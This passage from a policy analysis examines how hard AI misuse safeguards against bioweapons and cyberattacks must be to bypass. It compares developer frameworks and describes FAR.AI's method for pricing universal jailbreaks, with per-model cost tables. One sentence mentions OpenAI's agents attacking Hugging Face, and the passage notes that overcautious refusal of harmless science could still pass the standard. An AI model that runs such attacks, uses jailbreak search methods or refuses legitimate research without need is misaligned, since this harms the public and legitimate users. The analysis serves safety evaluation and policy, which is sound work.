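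The stricter settings would arrive during an epidemic, just when legitimate researchers urgently needed help with tests, treatments and vaccines. A blanket block on biology could cause more deaths than it prevented, so verified access has to be working before an attack. Ordinary people would also ask many more questions about viruses. If ten times as many harmless users asked them, the detector in the earlier example would flag 100,000 harmless people a year instead of 10,000, and reviewers would struggle to find the few dangerous users.

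The developer would then have to decide when to relax the stricter settings. If the extra attempts came only from imitation and faded as they seem to after shootings, it could do so fairly soon, allowing for the months an attack takes to prepare. If people had learned that the method works, it might have to keep the settings until DNA screening or other defences had improved. The developer could learn more from the number of accounts that persistently ask for dangerous help than from the amount of news coverage.

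The review *Copycat in Suicide* argues that detailed coverage of notorious killings can give potential offenders both inspiration and a method. Fox and colleagues' findings weaken the general case for reducing coverage, but not the case for withholding the method. After an AI-enabled attack, the most useful details to an imitator would be which model and virus the attacker used and how they got past the model's safeguards. Other developers and governments need these details quickly, but the public can mostly wait until the weakness has been fixed.

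When an AI company warns governments and customers that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it may also encourage someone who had assumed the task was impossible. No evidence shows that this has happened, and outsiders need such findings to judge the company's safeguards. Companies could reduce the risk by also publishing how many people tried to misuse their models and failed, since potential attackers who hear only about successes will overestimate their chances.

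## What robustness do developers and standards require today?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the attackers they worry about and the harms they want to prevent. But neither has published how much expected harm it would accept or how many people it expects to attempt an attack, so nobody can work out from their rules how many hours or months a safeguard must resist attack. The clearest pass-or-fail test, from the outside research organisation FAR.AI, sets only a minimum.

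### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

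This definition sets a threshold for harm but no limit on its likelihood. An attack that would kill 5,000 people counts as severe whether its yearly chance is one in ten or one in 10,000, and the framework gives the advisory group no figure for an acceptable chance.

At the High level, OpenAI assumes the attacker is a novice with basic technical training. Its framework sets no minimum for the effort this person would need to get past the safeguards. OpenAI says it will choose a measure and a threshold for each safeguard. Suggested measures include how often red teams succeed with given resources, how common jailbreaks were in earlier releases, how long the company takes to patch new ones, and how many accounts a red team can open undetected. These are close to the measurements that Clymer and colleagues need for their calculation, but the framework gives no thresholds for them. OpenAI also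 says monitoring should catch misuse within "an acceptable time frame", without defining it.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built a monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The system looks for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, so the 30-minute figure does not show how quickly OpenAI would stop a person using a jailbreak.

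In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework because GPT-6 Astra had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't describe that standard.

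### What the law adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (2026) says it still bases its approach to the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework, including where that approach goes beyond what the law requires.

The legal document covers much smaller disasters. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tokyo subway attack fell short of this death threshold, while any epidemic in Righetti's model would exceed it at least 200-fold.

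OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical and biological weapons. It must also record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop being valid. A sudden rise in the number of attackers would be one such condition. But the document doesn't give an acceptable probability. Instead, OpenAI compares the model with a set of capability tiers, adds a safety margin and makes a judgement. The document mentions deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but none for fixing jailbreaks.

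### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report required only "significant obstacles", but the company has since drafted more detailed rules for cybersecurity. The draft sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Anthropic intends to block all prohibited requests, which include writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. It also expects to block riskier professional work, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate. The rules specify what the safeguards should block, but not how hard they should be to bypass.

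The AI Security Institute wants developers to keep checking the risk after release, but it leaves them to set their own thresholds for safeguard strength. It expects some developers to need stricter thresholds than others. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which the institute helped to write, shows what a fuller requirement would contain.

| | Attacker | Required effort | Harm | Response time | Number of attackers |
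|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Novices with basic training, or experts at the Critical level | Not stated | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Acceptable" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The same | Not stated | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Legal deadlines, for reporting only | Not stated |
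| Anthropic, 2025 safeguards report | Mainly novices who need help for weeks or months | "Significant obstacles" | No numerical limit | Often 1 to 10 days, as an expectation | Watched for changes |
| Clymer and colleagues, example safety case | Novices with less than $30,000 | Calculated from the limit | A limit on expected harm, set by the developer | One month in the example | An input that experts estimate |

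### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), FAR.AI tries to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

Each combination faced up to three rounds of harmful requests in each of five domains. To pass the first round in a domain, it had to work on at least four of eight requests. In the second round, it had to work on at least half of 24 new requests. The last round used all 72 requests for the domain, and a combination that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

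The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries random combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on 103 requests in total, enough to tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one fairly reliably. The expected cost is:

*price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates*

For example, if one combination in ten passes the first test, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal and each query costs 10 cents, the search takes 875 queries and costs about $88. The correction raises the estimate when the successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea, because a random search is then less likely to find one.

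| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

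An attacker who would accept a universal jailbreak in any of the five domains would pay only about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. An experienced attacker would need far fewer tries than one searching at random, only one or two on average. On Grok, 77% of the combinations the red-teamer chose were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random combinations. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. Neither random search nor the red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol.

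Timm and colleagues report $14,200 when the random search found nothing. They intend it as a minimum, based on the rule that if 1,000 tries produce no success, the true success rate is probably below about three in 1,000. But they give the same figure for every such case, although companies charge different prices per query. They also give it both for an attacker who tests eight requests first and for one who runs the full test on every combination. By their formula, the first attacker should pay only about a thirteenth as much when nearly every combination fails early. If $14,200 is right for the full test, the first attacker's minimum would be about $1,100. The lower figure would not change the ranking of the models, which stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

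The search could also have overlooked universal jailbreaks in biology, because the automated grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample of answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The grader missed 27% for explosives, which would limit scores there to 73%, yet the search still found universal jailbreaks. So in at least one domain, the grader must miss fewer of the strongest jailbreaks' successes than its rate in the sample suggests.

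Biological safeguards can improve quickly. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

### What the minimal standard demands

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires that no "known or readily discoverable" jailbreak can reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say it is complicated to decide how robust a model should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. They argue that a minimum is much easier to set, because developers have publicly described the necessary defences, several companies already use them, and a cheap automated search can reveal when a model lacks them.

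This reasoning doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers there are. If a search that costs a few hundred dollars can defeat a model in four domains, and competitors have shown how to prevent that, a developer needs a good reason not to fix it. When a model passes the standard, we therefore learn little about how much risk remains. The standard covers only fixed jailbreaks, not methods that adapt to a model's answers, which are more expensive but can work better against well-defended systems. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, yet FAR.AI's search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

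A real attacker's costs would also differ from these prices. The prices are for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, which a novice would struggle to build, and they leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help anyone carry out an attack.

All 360 requests in the main test were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless ones. A chatbot that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score on the chemical requests. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a model that also refuses scientists' harmless requests, the kind of burden that Anthropic later reduced for Fable 5.

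### Switching to another model

An attacker who gives up on Fable can try Grok, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect only against misuse of abilities that less protected models lack.

Suppose the leading model would add 12,000 deaths a year without safeguards, as in Righetti's main scenario, and an open-weight model would add 9,000. Perfect safeguards on the leading model could prevent at most 3,000 deaths. If the developer counts only the deaths its model adds beyond the open-weight model's, it can meet a limit of 1,000 by cutting the 3,000 by two thirds. If it counts all the deaths its model could contribute to, it has to cut the 12,000 by 92%. The first method describes the effect of the developer's choice more accurately, but if two companies sold equally dangerous models without safeguards, each could say that its own model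 added no deaths.

OpenAI allows for this problem in a clause on "marginal risk". It may relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and if it judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

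OpenAI can easily be more protective than a competitor with no safeguards, so most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk. Whether OpenAI meets that condition depends on who the attackers are. A specialist may be able to work from an open-weight model's shorter or less reliable answers, while a novice may need the best model available to explain every step and spot mistakes. Relaxing the safeguards could therefore add little risk from specialists but a lot from novices.

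OpenAI and Anthropic also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach it even if several open-weight models offer the same help. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks uses the tools available now as its baseline. Anthropic wants Fable to find and fix software flaws that many other models could find anyway. For biology, OpenAI's baseline keeps the High warning in place as open-weight models catch up, while Anthropic's approach would better show how much one company's safeguards can still prevent.

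Attackers can already switch to models with weaker safeguards. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the intermediary platform sent rejected requests to such models. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to draft harmful requests and generate the answers they used to build their grading guide. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests because commercial models often refused. This shows that an open-weight model can produce such material, but the researchers didn't test whether its answers would be good enough for an attack.

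### What a lead of a few months buys

If open-weight models reach a dangerous level some months after the leading closed models, safeguards on the closed models can postpone the danger but not prevent it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.3 months, the rate used earlier, a model six months behind the leader would manage tasks only about two fifths as long. Six months later, open-weight models would reach the leader's current level, and nobody could withdraw them or ban their users.

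Delaying attackers' access to such a model still saves lives. At 12,000 added deaths a year, a three-month delay would prevent 3,000 expected deaths, and a one-year delay would prevent 12,000. If attackers were thirty times rarer, those figures would be 100 and 400. The benefit is larger if governments use the time to require DNA screening or prepare vaccines, because the open-weight model would then add less risk when it arrived. The benefit is smaller if attackers wait, since someone who knows that an open-weight model will be good enough in six months has little reason to work on jailbreaks in the meantime.

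A lead over open-weight models protects better against attackers who need the newest abilities than against those who could already use an older model. Once an open-weight model can guide a novice through making a known virus, better safeguards on other models won't take that help away. They can still stop attackers from getting help to design something deadlier. In Righetti's more pessimistic scenario, that kind of help accounted for about three quarters of the deaths that AI added.

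### Attackers who find their own jailbreaks

Developers and testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks partly because a novice can copy one and use it for a whole project. Critics object that a serious attacker may be able to find narrower jailbreaks as needed. Suppose a skilled attacker needs ten of them, each taking ten hours to find, for a project that would take three months with an unprotected model. If half of attackers give up each time the required time doubles, the extra 100 hours would deter about 17% of those who would have lasted three months. Blocking every universal jailbreak could therefore do little to slow this attacker.

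Anthropic's draft scale includes breadth because a broad jailbreak is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. Breadth is only one of the scale's four components, so a narrow jailbreak can still be serious.

Monitoring is another answer to the critics. If each of the ten jailbreaks takes 20 failed attempts, and each failure carries the 2% chance of a ban used earlier, the attacker has a 98% chance of losing at least one account. Monitoring is a much weaker defence against a group whose members can search for jailbreaks under several identities.

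FAR.AI's test is likely to miss narrow jailbreaks. A technique that reliably got answers to a third of the biology requests would usually fail the first round and not be counted, even if those requests covered everything a particular attacker needed. Clymer and colleagues' proposed measurement handles this better because it counts the requests a red team gets answered, whether the team uses one universal jailbreak or many narrow ones.

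### How the requirements compare with the calculated targets

In the earlier examples, cutting an AI model's added risk tenfold required a delay of about six months if attackers could manage slowly without AI, and 27 months if they couldn't. The companies' stated requirements don't commit them to either delay, and the public test results don't show that they achieve one. UK AISI's expert spent seven hours on the better-defended system in 2025. Even if a novice needed 100 times as long, the work would take only a little over four months full-time.

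FAR.AI's prices can't be converted into a delay, because an automated search may need many queries but very little of the attacker's time. Even $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, so a novice could afford to break the safeguards of a model that meets the Minimal Standard.

These requirements can also be stricter than the illustrative limit of 1,000 added deaths a year. If attackers are thirty times rarer than Righetti's main rates suggest, an unprotected model would meet that limit but fail the Minimal Standard and OpenAI's requirements for a High model. A developer might still have good reason to follow the stricter rules, since basic protection takes few resources and the low estimate could be wrong. But the more its safeguards obstruct harmless users, the more the developer needs an estimate of attacker numbers to justify them.
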